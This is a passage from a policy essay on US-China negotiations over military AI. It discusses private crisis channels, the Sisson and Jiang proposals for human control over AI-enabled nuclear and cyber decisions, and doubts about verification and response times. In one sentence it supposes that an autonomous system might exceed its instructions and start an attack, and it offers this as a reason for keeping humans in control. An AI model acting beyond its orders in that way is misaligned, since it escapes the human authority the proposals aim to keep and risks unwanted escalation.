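A state that had attacked on purpose could send the same message and call the attack an accident, and the delay might give it time to do more damage. Chinese officials could confirm that the intrusion had ended without learning who had ordered it. A false statement is also less risky in private, where journalists and legislators can't compare it with other evidence. Citizens and allies would learn nothing from the channel unless one side published a summary.

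Private channels could therefore work well for exempted uses involved in accidents at sea or in computer networks, where each side has part of the evidence. They are less useful for nuclear command in peacetime, because a rival has no event against which to check what it is told.

### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published more specific proposals, which are described in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Each wrote part of Brookings' article on human control of military AI. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since October 2019. Sisson's earlier proposals, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, also drew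 on that dialogue.

Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Her rule would still let a human order such an attack.

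Jiang proposes that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposes protecting energy, finance and healthcare networks, and setting up a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

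He also wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words for different levels of autonomy. This may be the most useful of the proposals for reassurance. A definition could specify, for example, that an officer must see the evidence for each target and have time to reject it. Publishing that definition wouldn't reveal how well any weapon performs, though it might hint at commanders' reaction times.

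The proposals fit the central claim because they all concern military uses that domestic laws exempt. But most of them call for limits rather than disclosure, as does the measure that delegates in the UNIDIR survey rated highest for impact. Compliance would be hard to check. After a cyberattack on a power grid, for example, investigators might identify the software but not whether a person or a program had started the attack. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

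### The case against the talks

One objection to the talks is that each side may use them to spy on the other. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, argued in July that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI and how it is getting there. In the remarks Chow quotes, she asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She meant this as a reason to keep talking, but a Chinese official who read it would have a good reason to say as little as possible.

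Safety talks also get mixed up with trade. China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and it might ask for advanced chips in return for answers about its weapons. The United States tightened its chip restrictions the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions, but Chinese negotiators may find it hard to separate the two.

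Trump's position adds to the doubt. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describe Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting limits at the September and November meetings. China gains a reputation for responsibility from such appeals without disclosing anything about its forces. Critics could fairly ask whether states benefit from the talks by wording their statements well.

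Washington also has no obvious office to run talks with China. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. In the United States, the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share the work, and the Treasury secretary has led the recent talks. The Geneva channel has already lapsed once, which Asia Society blames mainly on how it was staffed.

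The most practical doubt is whether China would respond quickly enough. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Sisson and Jiang worry about incidents that leave only minutes to respond. The two governments could agree in advance on a few short messages, such as "unauthorised" or "under investigation", and let duty officers send them without asking permission. Xi would have to delegate that authority before a crisis, and the balloon episode gives little reason to expect that he would.
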